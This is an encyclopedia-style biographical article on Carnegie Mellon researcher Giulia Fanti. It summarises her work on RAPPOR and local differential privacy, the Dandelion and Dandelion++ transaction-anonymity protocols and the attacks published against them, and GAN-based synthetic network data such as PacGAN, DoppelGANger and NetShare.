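# Giulia Fanti: career and research

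## Education, academic posts and awards

Giulia Fanti is an electrical engineer and computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. She studies the security and privacy of data that people share, either on purpose, as when a company publishes a dataset, or as a by-product of using a network. Her early privacy research examines how to spread a message or a cryptocurrency payment through a network without revealing who sent it. Since about 2019 she has also worked on synthetic data, which are artificial records similar enough to a real dataset that people can share them or train models on them instead. Her more recent projects deal with mobile payments in East Africa and with training language models on private data.

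### From Olin College to Carnegie Mellon

Fanti earned a B.S. in electrical and computer engineering from Olin College of Engineering in 2010. Her publications list begins with two papers from that year on wireless power transfer. She then went to the University of California, Berkeley, where she earned an M.S. (2012) and a PhD in electrical engineering and computer science under Kannan Ramchandran, with a Graduate Research Fellowship from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Her first Berkeley papers, in 2013, were on graph signal processing, the analysis of data attached to the nodes of a network. By 2014 she had turned to privacy, working on private searches of public databases and on Rangzen, a system for getting around government communication blackouts. Her 2015 thesis, "Privacy-preserving Messaging and Search: A Collaborative Approach", covers both topics.

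According to a 2015 profile for MIT's Rising Stars programme, Giulia Fanti was then a sixth-year doctoral student and had just won a best paper award at SIGMETRICS, a leading conference on the performance of computer systems. She wrote the winning paper, on hiding the source of a rumour, with Peter Kairouz, Sewoong Oh and Pramod Viswanath, who were all at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign.

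Fanti's next stop was also Illinois, though few sources cover this period. Fanti (2019) recalled in *P2P Privacy Attacks*, an October talk at the Bitcoin research company Chaincode Labs, that the group's Bitcoin work had started at Illinois three years earlier. When Fanti, Viswanath and Shaileshh Bojja Venkatakrishnan published their Bitcoin redesign Dandelion in January 2017, the news site CyberScoop called all three University of Illinois researchers. A postdoctoral post with Viswanath would fit both accounts, but neither gives a job title or dates, and Fanti's short biography omits the period.

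Fanti had joined Carnegie Mellon as an assistant professor by January 2018. Schiess (2018) gave her that title in *Professors receive grant to develop protocols to preserve cyber anonymity*, which announced a $900,000 NSF grant for her team with Viswanath and Oh. The earliest Carnegie Mellon teaching listed in an older staff profile, the university's *Giulia Fanti*, is from spring 2018. Neither page gives the day or month of her appointment.

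The date of Fanti's promotion is also known only roughly, as falling between a 2024 paper and a 2025 event. *Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2024), published in a journal in the middle of that year, lists her as an assistant professor in its author notes. Energy Conference Network, an events company, billed her as the Angel Jordan Associate Professor of Electrical and Computer Engineering for the 2025 event.

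### Awards

Most of the personal awards came within about three years, while Fanti was an assistant professor.

| Year | Award | Awarding body |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Faculty Award | Google |
| 2020 | Young Investigator award | US Air Force Research Laboratory |
| 2021 or earlier | Faculty Award | JP Morgan Chase |
| 2021 | Sloan Research Fellowship | Alfred P. Sloan Foundation |
| 2021 | Rising Star Faculty Award | Intel |
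| 2022 | Rising Star Research Award | ACM SIGMETRICS |
| 2024–25 | CAREER award | National Science Foundation |

Intel's 2021 award went to ten early-career professors in fields from chip design to language processing. The award from ACM SIGMETRICS, the research community that runs the conference, is closer to Fanti's subject. According to the citation, she received it for "fundamental and interdisciplinary research on scalable systems for data sharing" that keeps the data secure and private.

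Carnegie Mellon University's *The National Science Foundation CAREER Awardees Supercharging STEM* lists Fanti among the winners of the CAREER award, the NSF's grant for early-career faculty. It is unclear what research the grant funds, because the university's entry gives no project title and describes her research in nearly the same words that Intel printed in 2021. The grant may be NSF award 2338772, which the agency's repository links to the paper *Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing*. But this match is a guess, because the repository record includes neither the programme's name nor an abstract, and the paper's acknowledgements cite two other NSF grants.

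Besides the 2015 prize, Fanti and her co-authors won best paper at MobiHoc, a mobile networking conference, in 2019 for work on blockchains, and a privacy award at the SOUPS conference in 2025 for work on mobile money in Kenya.

### Current posts and advisory roles

Fanti has courtesy appointments in the computer science and machine learning departments at Carnegie Mellon and belongs to CyLab, the university's security and privacy institute. By 2021 she was a founding co-director of CyLab-Africa, a centre for making the continent's financial technology more secure, and she now directs the Upanzi Network at CMU-Africa with Moise Busogi. She also co-directs the Initiative for Cryptocurrencies and Contracts (IC3). In March 2026 she announced a visit to the Simons Institute at Berkeley for a programme on federated learning, in which many parties train one model without pooling their data.

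The Atlantic Council's profile *Giulia Fanti* lists her as a nonresident senior fellow of its GeoEconomics Center. She co-wrote two 2022 papers for the center on the security and privacy of central bank digital currencies. She was a member of the US Department of Commerce's Information Security and Privacy Advisory Board in 2022 and still in mid-2024, but newer biographies describe this service as past. The World Economic Forum has twice named her a fellow of its Global Future Council on Cybersecurity.

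### Synthetic data and differential privacy

Synthetic data comes from a generative model, which learns from examples to produce new ones of the same kind. A hospital could train such a model on its patient records and publish a table of invented patients with the same mix of ages and diagnoses. The table could still expose real patients, because a model can memorise an unusual record and reproduce it almost unchanged. The hospital needs a privacy guarantee that covers the whole procedure, from real records to published table.

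Differential privacy is the most common form of that promise. It is a mathematical guarantee that the output of a computation changes little when one person's data enters or leaves the input. Take any two datasets X₀ and X₁ that differ in a single record. In the standard definition, which Lin and colleagues also use, a randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

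P(M(X₀) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(X₁) ∈ S) + δ

The number ε (epsilon) measures how much the computation can reveal about one person, and a smaller ε means more privacy. The term δ is a small allowance for exceeding the limit that ε sets. If both are zero, the two probabilities must be equal and the output carries no information about anybody. The examples below omit δ.

Randomised response is a survey technique from the 1960s for asking sensitive yes-or-no questions. Each respondent tosses a coin in secret and tells the truth if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the respondent tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Respondents therefore give the true answer with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 and the false one with probability 1/4. A person whose true answer is "yes" is three times as likely to say "yes" as a person whose true answer is "no". This ratio is e^ε, so epsilon is ln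 3, or about 1.1. According to the tutorial *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024), a survey achieves a given epsilon if respondents tell the truth with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

An epsilon of 1.1 still leaks some information. An observer who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a respondent's true answer is "yes", and then hears "yes", should raise that estimate to about 43 percent. The respondent can still plausibly deny that "yes" is the true answer.

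The pollster can still estimate what fraction of the group has the true answer "yes". If that fraction is t, the expected share of "yes" replies is Y = 1/4 + t/2, which gives the estimate t = 2(Y − 1/4) that appears in Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova (2014), *RAPPOR*. With 350 "yes" replies out of 1,000, the estimate is 20 percent. Its standard error is about 3 percentage points, against 1.3 if everyone answered truthfully, so the pollster needs between five and six times as many respondents for the same accuracy.

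Differential privacy does not hide the 20 percent itself. A pollster wants that figure to be known, but a company may regard an average as a trade secret. Fanti's work with Zinan Lin and Vyas Sekar also addresses this problem.

### Learning unknown strings with RAPPOR

In the coin-toss survey, nobody has to trust the pollster because each person adds the noise before answering. Researchers call this local differential privacy. It lets a software company collect statistics from millions of devices without holding the raw data, and Google built RAPPOR for that purpose. Erlingsson and colleagues described how Chrome used RAPPOR, among users who had agreed to send statistics, to detect malicious software that hijacks settings such as the search provider.

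Asking the same person every day breaks the simple scheme. Each "yes" multiplies the odds that the true answer is "yes" by three and each "no" divides them by three, so 75 "yes" replies out of 100 leave odds of 3⁵⁰ to 1. RAPPOR therefore adds noise twice. The browser first turns a string, such as a homepage address, into a short row of bits called a Bloom filter, using hash functions to pick which bits to set to 1. It randomises those bits once and stores the result permanently. It then randomises the stored bits again for each report, because sending the same noisy row every time would give the user a permanent tracking number. Even someone collecting reports for years can recover only the stored row, which is itself noisy.

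Google could decode these reports only by checking them against a list of candidate strings, and only one variable at a time. Fanti, Pihur and Erlingsson (2015) aimed to remove both restrictions in *Building a RAPPOR with the Unknown*. Fanti was still at Berkeley, and Pihur and Erlingsson were at Google. The paper appeared at the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium in 2016.

The first restriction matters because a harmless-looking homepage becomes suspect if it turns up mostly on machines with a certain piece of malware. To find such links, the analyst needs a joint distribution, a table of how often each pair of values occurs together. In the paper, the analyst estimates this table with the expectation-maximisation algorithm, starting from one in which all pairs are equally likely. The analyst uses Bayes' theorem to work out how probable each pair is for every noisy report, averages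 those probabilities over all reports to get a better table, and repeats the process until the table barely changes. Rare values that the analyst cannot identify must go into an "other" category, because leaving them out badly biases the estimates for the rest.

As a test, the researchers used public data on 200,000 Google Play Store apps to simulate RAPPOR reports of each app's category and whether it was free, then estimated the table from the reports alone. The estimates tracked the true frequencies. Using a significance test they built for such noisy data, the researchers also correctly found that paid apps are more common in some categories than in others.

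The task is harder without a list of candidates. Each user now sends three noisy reports: one of the whole string and two of short fragments from random positions in it. Each report uses a third of the privacy budget, so the total stays within the original epsilon. The analyst finds which fragments are common at each position and which tend to occur together, then builds candidate strings in which every pair of fragments tends to occur together. The paper gives the example of "rabbit" and "hermit" split into two-letter fragments. A single false link between "he" and "bb" is enough to produce the spurious candidate "hebbit". The whole-string reports then eliminate it, because almost none of them match it.

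The method works, at a steep cost. The researchers simulated a million reports drawn from 100 web addresses, with an overall epsilon of 4.39:

| What the analyst had | Epsilon per report | Addresses found |
|---|---|---|
| Full list of addresses | 4.39 | 75 |
| Full list of addresses | 1.46 | 23 |
| No list, two-letter fragments | 1.46 | 5, plus one false one |

Dividing the privacy budget causes most of the loss, even before the missing list has any effect. The five addresses were the most frequent ones, which an analyst looking for a widespread problem would want first. But an epsilon of 4.39 gives weak protection, because one person's reports can shift the odds about that person by a factor of 81, compared with 3 in the coin-toss survey. Fanti and colleagues chose it only for demonstration, and with a stricter setting the method would find fewer strings from the same number of users.

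Some of these weaknesses would affect any method. In the worst case, learning the distribution of unknown six-letter words takes on the order of 300 million samples, and local noise raises that number further. Other weaknesses are specific to this algorithm. It has to go through every report again at each step, which is slow for a large population, and the researchers had no evidence that an equal three-way split of the budget was best.

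Chrome's developers stopped using RAPPOR for two web-page features because they had switched to another measurement system (Kochi, 2018, *Remove RAPPOR stat collecting code*).

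## Hiding who sent a message or a payment

Encryption can hide the content of a message, but it leaves the metadata, which shows who sent the message, to whom and when. An observer who sees when a message reaches different people in a network, or just which of them have it, can often infer who sent it first. Between 2014 and 2018, Fanti and several co-authors designed three protocols to prevent this: adaptive diffusion for messages between friends, and Dandelion and Dandelion++ for cryptocurrency payments.

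Fanti began this work as Ramchandran's student at Berkeley. She wrote *Spy vs. Spy* (2014) with Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath of Illinois. The paper introduced adaptive diffusion and won the 2015 SIGMETRICS prize. Fanti then wrote *Dandelion* (2017) at Illinois with Viswanath and Bojja Venkatakrishnan. Fanti and Bradley Denby, both at Carnegie Mellon, wrote *Dandelion++* (2018) with Bojja Venkatakrishnan at MIT and Viswanath, Surya Bakshi, Shruti Bhargava and Andrew Miller at Illinois. Only Fanti and Viswanath worked on all three papers.

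### Adaptive diffusion

Apps for anonymous posting, such as Secret and Whisper, kept a record of each author on a central server, where hackers or anyone with a court order could get it. Fanti and colleagues studied a system in which messages pass directly between contacts instead. They assumed an attacker who knows the whole contact network and takes one snapshot of who has the message, without learning when or from whom each person got it. Police could take such a snapshot by noting who attends a protest announced in the message.

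If everyone forwards the message to all their contacts at once, the source sits at the exact centre of the informed group. Random delays do little to hide the source. On a regular tree (a network without loops in which everyone has the same number of contacts), the attacker's chance of identifying the source stays above a fixed level however large the group grows.

Adaptive diffusion moves the centre away from the source. Suppose everyone has three contacts:

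1. The source sends the message to one random contact, who becomes the "virtual source", the centre of the spread.
2. The virtual source forwards it to its two other contacts. The true source is now one of three people at the edge.
3. Every two time steps, the virtual source either keeps its role or hands it to a random contact, never back to the previous holder. If it keeps the role, the message spreads one step outwards in every direction. If it hands the role over, the message spreads only on the new holder's side, until the group is symmetric around that person.

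The probability of keeping the role depends on the number of contacts d, the time t and the distance h between the virtual source and the true one:

α = ((d − 1)^(t/2 − h + 1) − 1) / ((d − 1)^(t/2 + 1) − 1)

At the first decision, d = 3, t = 2 and h = 1, so the virtual source keeps its role with probability 1/3. Two steps later, ten people have the message: the virtual source, the three people next to it and the six people two steps away. The true source is among the three with probability 1/3 and among the six with probability 2/3. Each of the nine is therefore the source with probability 1/9, so the attacker can only guess among them.

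For d greater than 2, the probability of detection after T steps is at most

(d − 2) / (2(d − 1)^((T + 1)/2) − d)

With three contacts each and nine steps, this is 1/61, in a group of at least 62 people. But the message can take up to twice as long to reach a given number of people as it would with immediate forwarding.

The guarantee weakens when people have different numbers of contacts. In a tree where half the people have three contacts and half have five, the group grows by a factor of about 2.8 per round, but the detection probability only halves. Real social networks also have loops. The researchers simulated the protocol on 9,502 Facebook users in New Orleans, after removing everyone with fewer than three friends. The attacker rarely found the source, even when told which pairs of friends the message had passed between, though not in which direction. But finding the best possible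 guess in a network with loops takes too much computation, so this attacker used an approximation, and a better one might succeed more often.

Repeated observation is a more basic weakness. Rácz and Richey (2020), in *Rumor source detection with multiple observations under adaptive diffusions*, proved that on a regular tree, three independent snapshots are enough for a simple algorithm to find the source with a probability that does not shrink as the group grows. This holds for every version of adaptive diffusion. Some protection remains if the observer has only two snapshots.

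The follow-up paper *Hiding the Rumor Source* (2015) covers the case where the attacker has spies inside the network. If each person other than the source is a spy with probability p, the attacker can blame whoever passed the message to the first spy to receive it. The first recipient is a spy with probability p, so this guess is right with probability at least p under any protocol.

### Dandelion

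Bitcoin records every payment in a public ledger, the blockchain, under a pseudonym. Anyone who links a pseudonym to an internet (IP) address can therefore trace that user's payments. The way transactions travel through the network can reveal this link. Each node, or participating computer, passes a new transaction to its neighbours after random delays, so the transaction spreads evenly around its source. By connecting a "supernode" to most of the network, researchers had already matched pseudonyms to IP addresses with up to 30 percent accuracy.

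Adaptive diffusion would not solve this, because on real networks it can stop spreading before everyone has the message, and every Bitcoin node needs every transaction. Dandelion spreads each transaction in two phases. In the "stem" phase, the transaction travels along a line of nodes, each of which passes it to a single successor. After every hop, the stem ends with a fixed probability q. In the "fluff" phase, the last node on the stem broadcasts the transaction in the usual way. Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues assumed the attacker can always trace the broadcast to this last node, so all the protection has to come from the stem.

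All nodes pass transactions along the same line, so a node's own transactions mix with those from nodes further back. If each sender chose random intermediaries instead, a spy who received a transaction would often have received it directly from its sender, because few other transactions would come over the same connection. Spies must not learn the line's layout beyond their immediate neighbours, so the nodes rebuild it every few minutes.

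The researchers measured anonymity against an attacker who controls a fraction p of the nodes. Each honest node sends one transaction, and the attacker assigns each transaction to an honest node. The attacker's recall for a node is 1 if the attacker assigns that node its own transaction and 0 otherwise. Precision for a node is its recall divided by the number of transactions the attacker assigns to it. The overall recall and precision are averages over all honest nodes.

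Precision captures plausible deniability. If there are 100 honest nodes and an attacker blames one of them for all 100 transactions, recall is 1 percent but precision is only 0.01 percent, because the accused can plausibly argue that no single node sent them all. An attacker who assigns the transactions at random, one per node, scores 1 percent on both.

No protocol can hold the attacker's best recall below p, for the reason given above: the first recipient may be a spy. Average precision is never lower than the square of average recall, so the floor for precision is p². Dandelion's recall is exactly p. For p below 1/3, its precision is at most

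(2p² / (1 − p)) · ln(2/p)

plus a term that vanishes as the network grows. An attacker with a tenth of the nodes, p = 0.1, would score as follows:

| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible under any protocol | 10% | 1% |
| Dandelion, line secret | 10% | at most about 6.7% |
| Dandelion, line known to the attacker | 10% | about 10% |

The researchers called Dandelion nearly optimal in how precision falls as p shrinks. At p = 0.1, the ceiling on an attacker's precision against Dandelion is more than six times the floor, and no better than the minimum of 6.6 percent against random intermediaries. At p = 0.01, Dandelion is clearly better, with precision of at most 0.11 percent, compared with at least 0.63 percent for random intermediaries. The published ceiling is deliberately loose to keep the formula simple, so Dandelion's true precision may be lower.

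### Dandelion++

Dandelion's guarantees assume that every node obeys the protocol, sends exactly one transaction and runs Dandelion. They also require a secret line. Fanti and colleagues showed how an attacker could exploit each assumption, and changed the design to match:

| Attack | Change in Dandelion++ |
|---|---|
| Spies work out the line | Each node has two possible successors, so paths cross |
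| Spies compare many transactions from one sender | Nodes keep the same routes for about ten minutes |
| Spies lie about how many connections they have, to attract more | Nodes pick successors at random, without asking |
| A spy drops a transaction instead of forwarding it | Each node starts a random timer and broadcasts the transaction itself if the timer runs out |
| Few honest nodes have upgraded, so most nodes offering Dandelion++ are spies | Nodes ignore whether a successor supports Dandelion++ |

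In a simulation with 50 nodes, 15 percent of them spies, learning the map of connections raised an attacker's precision by 0.12 when the nodes formed a line but by only 0.06 when each node had two successors.

Sending multiple transactions is a greater danger, because if each takes its own random route, the set of spies who see them first can identify the sender. In a network of 1,000 nodes where 30 percent are spies, an attacker can identify the sender more than 80 percent of the time after ten transactions per node. A Dandelion++ node therefore sends all its own transactions to one successor, and forwards everything that arrives over a given connection to the same next node. Fanti and colleagues proved that this keeps precision close to p², up to a logarithmic factor, as long as the map is secret.

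Fixed routes make it easier to tell that two transactions came from the same sender. An attacker who knows both the map and every node's forwarding choices also does slightly better against this design than against a line. The researchers advised developers who worry most about transactions being linked to consider keeping the line.

They tested a prototype with 30 nodes on the live Bitcoin network. Each hop added about 0.3 seconds, so the average stem of five to ten hops delays a payment by 1.5 to 3 seconds. The design does not protect against an internet provider that can cut a node off from the rest of the network.

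### Monero's adoption and Bitcoin's rejection

Monero, a cryptocurrency built for private payments, adopted Dandelion++. In *Another privacy-enhancing technology added to Monero*, ErCiccione (2020) announced in April 2020 that the code was in place and warned that a node benefits only when it communicates with other nodes running Dandelion++. Users received it a month later in version 0.16.0.0, which ErCiccione and selsta (2020) announced in *Monero 0.16.0.0 'Nitrogen Nebula' released*.

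Bitcoin's developers turned Dandelion down. Denby, Miller and colleagues (2017), including Fanti, drafted Bitcoin Improvement Proposal 156, also titled *Dandelion*, and Fanti submitted it in July 2018 in *BIP 156* (2018). In *BIP proposal*, posted to the developers' mailing list, Denby (2018) advised against choosing routes based on what peers report about themselves, because malicious nodes could exploit this. Yet the code that MarcoFalke (2018) offered in *Dandelion transaction relay (BIP 156)* chose successors from peers that had declared support for the protocol. Dandelion++ had rejected this method as unsafe while few nodes take part.

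That code never went into Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin software. In June 2020, ysangkok (2020), in *Reject 156 (expired)*, asked the maintainers to mark the expired proposal as rejected, adding that nobody could implement it at that point without allowing denial-of-service attacks, which overload nodes with traffic. Its status is now "Rejected". A node has to store and forward stem transactions while hiding them from its other peers, which Bitcoin Core's existing data structures do not allow. Bitcoin Optech's *Dandelion* lists research on stem routing that resists such attacks as early as 2018. The contributor behind a later request, *Dandelion++*, gave up in March 2021. An independent paper, *Improving Bitcoin Transaction Propagation by Leveraging Unreachable Nodes* (2020), calls the protocol "somewhat hard to implement".

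### Later criticism

Sharma, Gosain and Diaz (2022) present the most detailed challenge in *On the Anonymity of Peer-To-Peer Network Anonymity Schemes Used by Cryptocurrencies*. They model an attacker who runs nodes that follow the protocol, combines what those nodes observe and knows the map of stem connections. For each transaction that reaches one of these nodes, the attacker uses Bayes' theorem to calculate how likely each honest node is to be the sender. The researchers then convert the attacker's uncertainty into an equivalent number of equally likely senders.

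In a simulated network of 1,000 nodes where each relay continued the stem with probability 0.9, spies controlling 20 percent of the nodes intercepted about 70 percent of transactions. The median number of candidate senders was 8 for Dandelion and 32 for Dandelion++. When spies controlled only 1 percent of the nodes, the medians were 32 for Dandelion and 128 for Dandelion++.

A bigger network did not improve anonymity. When nodes are arranged in a line, a transaction from 35 hops away has less than a 3 percent chance of reaching the spy before the stem ends, so the spy can nearly rule out distant nodes as the source. The researchers concluded that neither scheme gives acceptable anonymity.

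Sharma and colleagues wrote that their results "do not directly contest" the earlier theorems, because the results measure uncertainty about individual transactions, whereas precision and recall score an attacker's best assignment of transactions to senders across the network. Some loss of anonymity is also unavoidable, since an attacker who controls 20 percent of the nodes can identify at least 20 percent of senders under any protocol. But a user who is one of only eight possible senders is poorly hidden, and an average over the network can obscure that.

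The dispute is about how quickly an attacker can learn the map. Sharma and colleagues recovered more than 98.5 percent of it by sending 100 transactions through each honest node and counting which nodes broadcast them. Bitcoin had roughly 5,500 servers in 2016, so the same attack would have needed 550,000 transactions in the ten minutes before the routes changed. Bitcoin was handling about 1,800 transactions in that time. But the researchers described ways to reduce the number needed, and spies can also use other people's transactions as probes.

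In their model, each node chooses anew for every transaction whether to broadcast it and where to forward it. Dandelion++ keeps these choices fixed for the whole period, so 100 probes over one connection would all follow the same path and reveal much less.

Sharma and colleagues proposed letting stems use all of a node's roughly 16 connections. In a calculation that counted only short paths, with spies making up 10 percent of nodes, this raised the median number of possible senders from 23 to 128. Fanti and colleagues had already found that using more connections helps when the attacker knows the map but hurts when the map is secret, so they chose two successors as a compromise.

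Dandelion++ assumes that honest nodes choose their connections at random and that spies cannot influence the choice. Measurements of Monero suggest that this assumption is a more immediate problem. *Friend or Foe?* (2025) reports that about 14 percent of the Monero peers observed behaved anomalously, and that a single entity controlled at least 1,582 nodes. These nodes distorted how peers find one another and gained positions where they could effectively trace a transaction by assuming that the first node to send it to them was its source. Monero responded with an update that steers connections away from suspicious groups of addresses, according to CryptoHead's *Monero (XMR) Rolls Out Update to Counter Spy Nodes* (2025).

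Two attacks from 2026 bypass the stem. *Are Unreachable Nodes Truly Safe?* describes how to isolate a Monero node by taking over all 12 of its outgoing connections, so that every node it could forward a transaction to is a spy. *Deanonymizing Monero Transactions in Tor Network* describes an attack on users who connect through Tor, a network that hides IP addresses. A node using Tor sends only its own transactions to its first contacts, so a spy among them can tell who created each one and then mark the traffic to trace the sender's real address.

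## Synthetic data with Zinan Lin and Vyas Sekar

Companies rarely share records of their network traffic, even with partners who could help them. Fanti, Zinan Lin and Vyas Sekar study whether synthetic data could replace those records. Lin earned a bachelor's degree at Tsinghua University in 2017, then began a PhD at Carnegie Mellon, where Fanti and Sekar co-advised him. He finished his PhD in 2023 and is now a principal researcher at Microsoft, according to Microsoft Research's *Zinan Lin*. Sekar, like Fanti, was in the department of electrical and computer engineering, and he was still at Carnegie Mellon when the three published together in 2024.

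Fanti and Sekar are also two of the four founders of Rockfish Data, a synthetic data company that announced a $4 million seed round in January 2025. Built In's *Rockfish Data* dates the company to 2022 and traces its software to research at Carnegie Mellon.

Network operators have good reasons to share data. An equipment vendor could use an operator's traffic records to tune its hardware for that operator, and researchers could use shared data to check each other's results. But the records could expose customers or reveal business secrets, such as what servers the operator owns and how heavily it uses them. Some companies restrict such data even between their own divisions.

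One older alternative is for an operator to mask the addresses in its records, but the more it masks, the less useful the records become. The others, simulators and hand-built statistical models, require an expert to decide which features of the traffic matter, and to start again for each new kind of data. Fanti, Lin and Sekar wanted a generative model that could learn those features by itself.

### PacGAN

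They chose generative adversarial networks (GANs), then the leading method for making artificial images. A GAN consists of two neural networks with opposing goals. The generator turns random numbers into artificial records. The discriminator receives real and artificial records and estimates the probability that each one is real. In the original version, the two compete over one quantity:

V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

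Here x is a real record, z is the random input, G(z) is the artificial record, D is the discriminator's estimate and E is an average. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to raise V and adjusting the generator to lower it. In theory, the generator does best when its records follow the same distribution as the real ones.

GANs often suffer from mode collapse, which means they produce only part of the variety in their training data. A GAN trained on handwritten digits might produce convincing 1s and 7s but no 4s. A discriminator that judges one image at a time has trouble detecting this, because each image can look realistic on its own.

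In *PacGAN*, Lin, Khetan and colleagues (2017), including Fanti but not Sekar, proposed giving the discriminator several records at once, either all real or all artificial, and having it judge them together. This helps because missing variety is easier to spot in a group. For example, thirty digits without a single 4 look suspicious even if each digit is perfect.

The paper illustrates the effect with numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Generator A produces nothing below 0.2 and spreads its output evenly over the rest. Generator B covers the whole range, but only 30 percent of its output falls in the lower half, instead of 50 percent. If half the packs are real and half artificial, the best possible discriminator is right this often:

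| Numbers per pack | Against generator A | Against generator B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 68% | 62% |
| 3 | 74% | 64% |

Against generator A, any number below 0.2 proves that the pack is real. A single real number falls below 0.2 in 20 percent of cases, while a real pair contains at least one such number in 36 percent. Packing therefore makes the collapsed generator easier to detect, and training pushes it harder towards the values it is missing. Lin and colleagues proved a general version of this result for an ideal discriminator and a simpler objective than the one above.

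Their main benchmark used images made of three random handwritten digits, one in each colour channel, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. A standard image GAN produced 79 of them on average. With packs of two, it produced all 1,000 in each of ten runs. Even packs of four made the discriminator only 0.3 percent larger, so extra capacity is unlikely to explain the improvement.

The improvement depends on the set-up. With a discriminator a quarter of the generator's size, the GAN produced 79 combinations without packing, 485 with packs of two and 667 with packs of four. The researchers noted that other GANs might find all 1,000 if properly tuned, and that an ordinary GAN had reportedly done so with a large enough discriminator.

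### DoppelGANger

Network data is harder to imitate than images of digits. A typical record combines a time series, such as a customer's hourly traffic, with fixed attributes, such as the customer's location and connection type. *Using GANs for Sharing Networked Time Series Data* (Lin, Jain et al., 2019) introduced DoppelGANger to generate both together. Fanti and Sekar co-authored the paper, which appeared at a measurement conference in 2020.

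DoppelGANger generates the attributes first and then a time series to match. In terms of probability, it splits the problem of producing attributes A and a series R into two:

P(A, R) = P(A) · P(R | A)

The network that produces the series receives the attributes again at every step. A second discriminator evaluates only the attributes, because a discriminator that also evaluates hundreds of measurements gives poor feedback on the attributes.

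Recurrent networks, the usual choice for time series, also work poorly on long series. They produce one value at a time while keeping an internal memory of earlier ones. After a few hundred steps, this memory fades and patterns such as yearly cycles disappear. DoppelGANger needs fewer steps because it produces several values in each. At five per step, a series of 550 daily values takes 110 steps.

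Mode collapse also returned, and existing remedies did not fix it. The researchers suspected the cause was the data's wide range. Some Wikipedia pages, for example, get more than 2,000 views a day and others fewer than ten. They rescaled every series to the same range and had the generator produce each series' minimum and maximum as two extra attributes, which they used to restore a realistic scale.

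They tested DoppelGANger on daily views of Wikipedia pages, broadband measurements from American homes, and records of computing tasks on a Google cluster of 12,500 machines. One test on the Wikipedia data measured autocorrelation, which is how closely a page's views on one day track its views a given number of days later. The error is the mean squared difference from the real pattern:

| Model | Error | Training time (hours) |
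|---|---|---|
| DoppelGANger | 0.0009 | 17 |
| RCGAN, a GAN for time series | 0.0103 | 29 |
| Basic GAN | 0.0190 | 5 |
| Recurrent network alone | 0.1222 | 22 |
| TimeGAN, a GAN for time series | 0.2384 | 258 |
| Hidden Markov model | 0.6030 | 8 |

DoppelGANger reproduced the weekly and yearly cycles. Even when trained on 500 pages instead of 50,000, it had a lower error (0.0024) than any competing model.

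A more practical test produced the headline result, "up to 43%" better accuracy. The researchers trained programs on synthetic Google data to predict how a task would end, for example in success or failure, and then tested them on real data. DoppelGANger's data gave the best results for all five types of predictor. The 43 percent is its lead over the next-best model when the predictor was a neural network. Trained on DoppelGANger's data, that network was 80 percent as accurate as when trained on real data. IBM also found internally that DoppelGANger closely matched the processor use of programs in its cloud.

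DoppelGANger cannot represent exchanges in which each side reacts to the other, such as the back-and-forth of an internet connection. It also does not account for physical limits. If a user asks for more large computing jobs than the training data contained, the model will not predict that the machines run out of memory.

### NetShare

Engineers who test network equipment or attack detectors often need records of individual packets, the small units in which data travels. Packets with the same source and destination addresses, the same two port numbers and the same protocol make up a flow. Earlier GANs treated each packet as an independent row in a table. As a result, when Yin, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested some of them on a trace from an internet backbone in *Practical GAN-based Synthetic IP Header Trace Generation using NetShare*, none generated a flow with more than one packet.

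NetShare turns the table into a set of time series. It merges the records from all measurement periods, sorts them into flows, and uses DoppelGANger to generate each flow, with the addresses, ports and protocol as its attributes. Flow sizes range from tens of bytes to hundreds of millions, so NetShare works with their logarithms. It represents port numbers in a numerical code learned from public traffic, because a code learned from the private data could leak information.

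Training on a whole trace would take too long, so NetShare cuts it into ten time slices. It trains a model on the first slice, then adapts copies of that model to the other slices in parallel. NetShare also tags each flow with the slices it appears in, so that long flows stay intact across slices.

Yin and colleagues used six public datasets, with up to a million records from each. Three contained flows from a Spanish internet provider, a simulated small business and a network of connected devices. The other three contained packets from an internet backbone, a data centre and a cyber-defence contest. Across measures such as flow size and the popularity of ports, NetShare's output was 46 percent closer to the real data than the output of the baselines, which were mostly GANs. In one test, a neural network trained on NetShare's data to recognise attacks reached 84 percent of the accuracy it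 achieved when trained on real data.

NetShare covers only the basic addressing information in each packet, not its contents. It does not reproduce the rules of a connection, such as the opening handshake, and the researchers did not test the timing between packets in detail.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because newer kinds of model have overtaken GANs. *NetDiffusion* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, and reported traffic closer to real traffic than GANs produced. *NetSSM* (2025) uses a state-space model, which reads a sequence in order and carries forward a compact summary of it. It can therefore learn how events late in a connection depend on how the connection began, which NetShare could not do. On a measure of difference where 0 is a perfect match, NetSSM scored 0.05, NetDiffusion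 0.06 and NetShare 0.18. Machine-learning generators are still poor at reproducing how a network's activity changes over time.

### How private the data is

Like other generative models, GANs can memorise training records. In *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022, revised from a 2021 conference paper), Lin, Sekar and Fanti asked how private a GAN's output is without special precautions. They considered an operator that trains a GAN on m records and publishes n artificial ones, but not the model.

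They proved that the output satisfies differential privacy for any ε, with a δ that grows in proportion to n/m, where n is the number of records published and m is the number of real records. This guarantee is weak, because publishing n of the real records at random would give a δ of the same order, n/m. Publishing 10 of 1,000 real records this way would give each person a 1 percent chance of complete exposure, and a useful δ has to be far smaller than 1/m. Publishing all m of them would give a δ of 1, which means no protection. The researchers concluded that meaningful differential privacy requires additional techniques.

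Their second theorem concerns membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a record was in the training data. The attacker's success is limited by r, the total variation distance between the GAN's output and the real distribution, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. An attacker who starts with a 50 percent chance of guessing correctly can be right at most (1 + r)/2 of the time, even with unlimited samples. The limit on r shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/4), where m is the number of training records, so halving the attacker's possible advantage takes 16 times as many records. The proof assumes something about how training selects a model that Lin and colleagues thought unlikely to hold exactly in practice.

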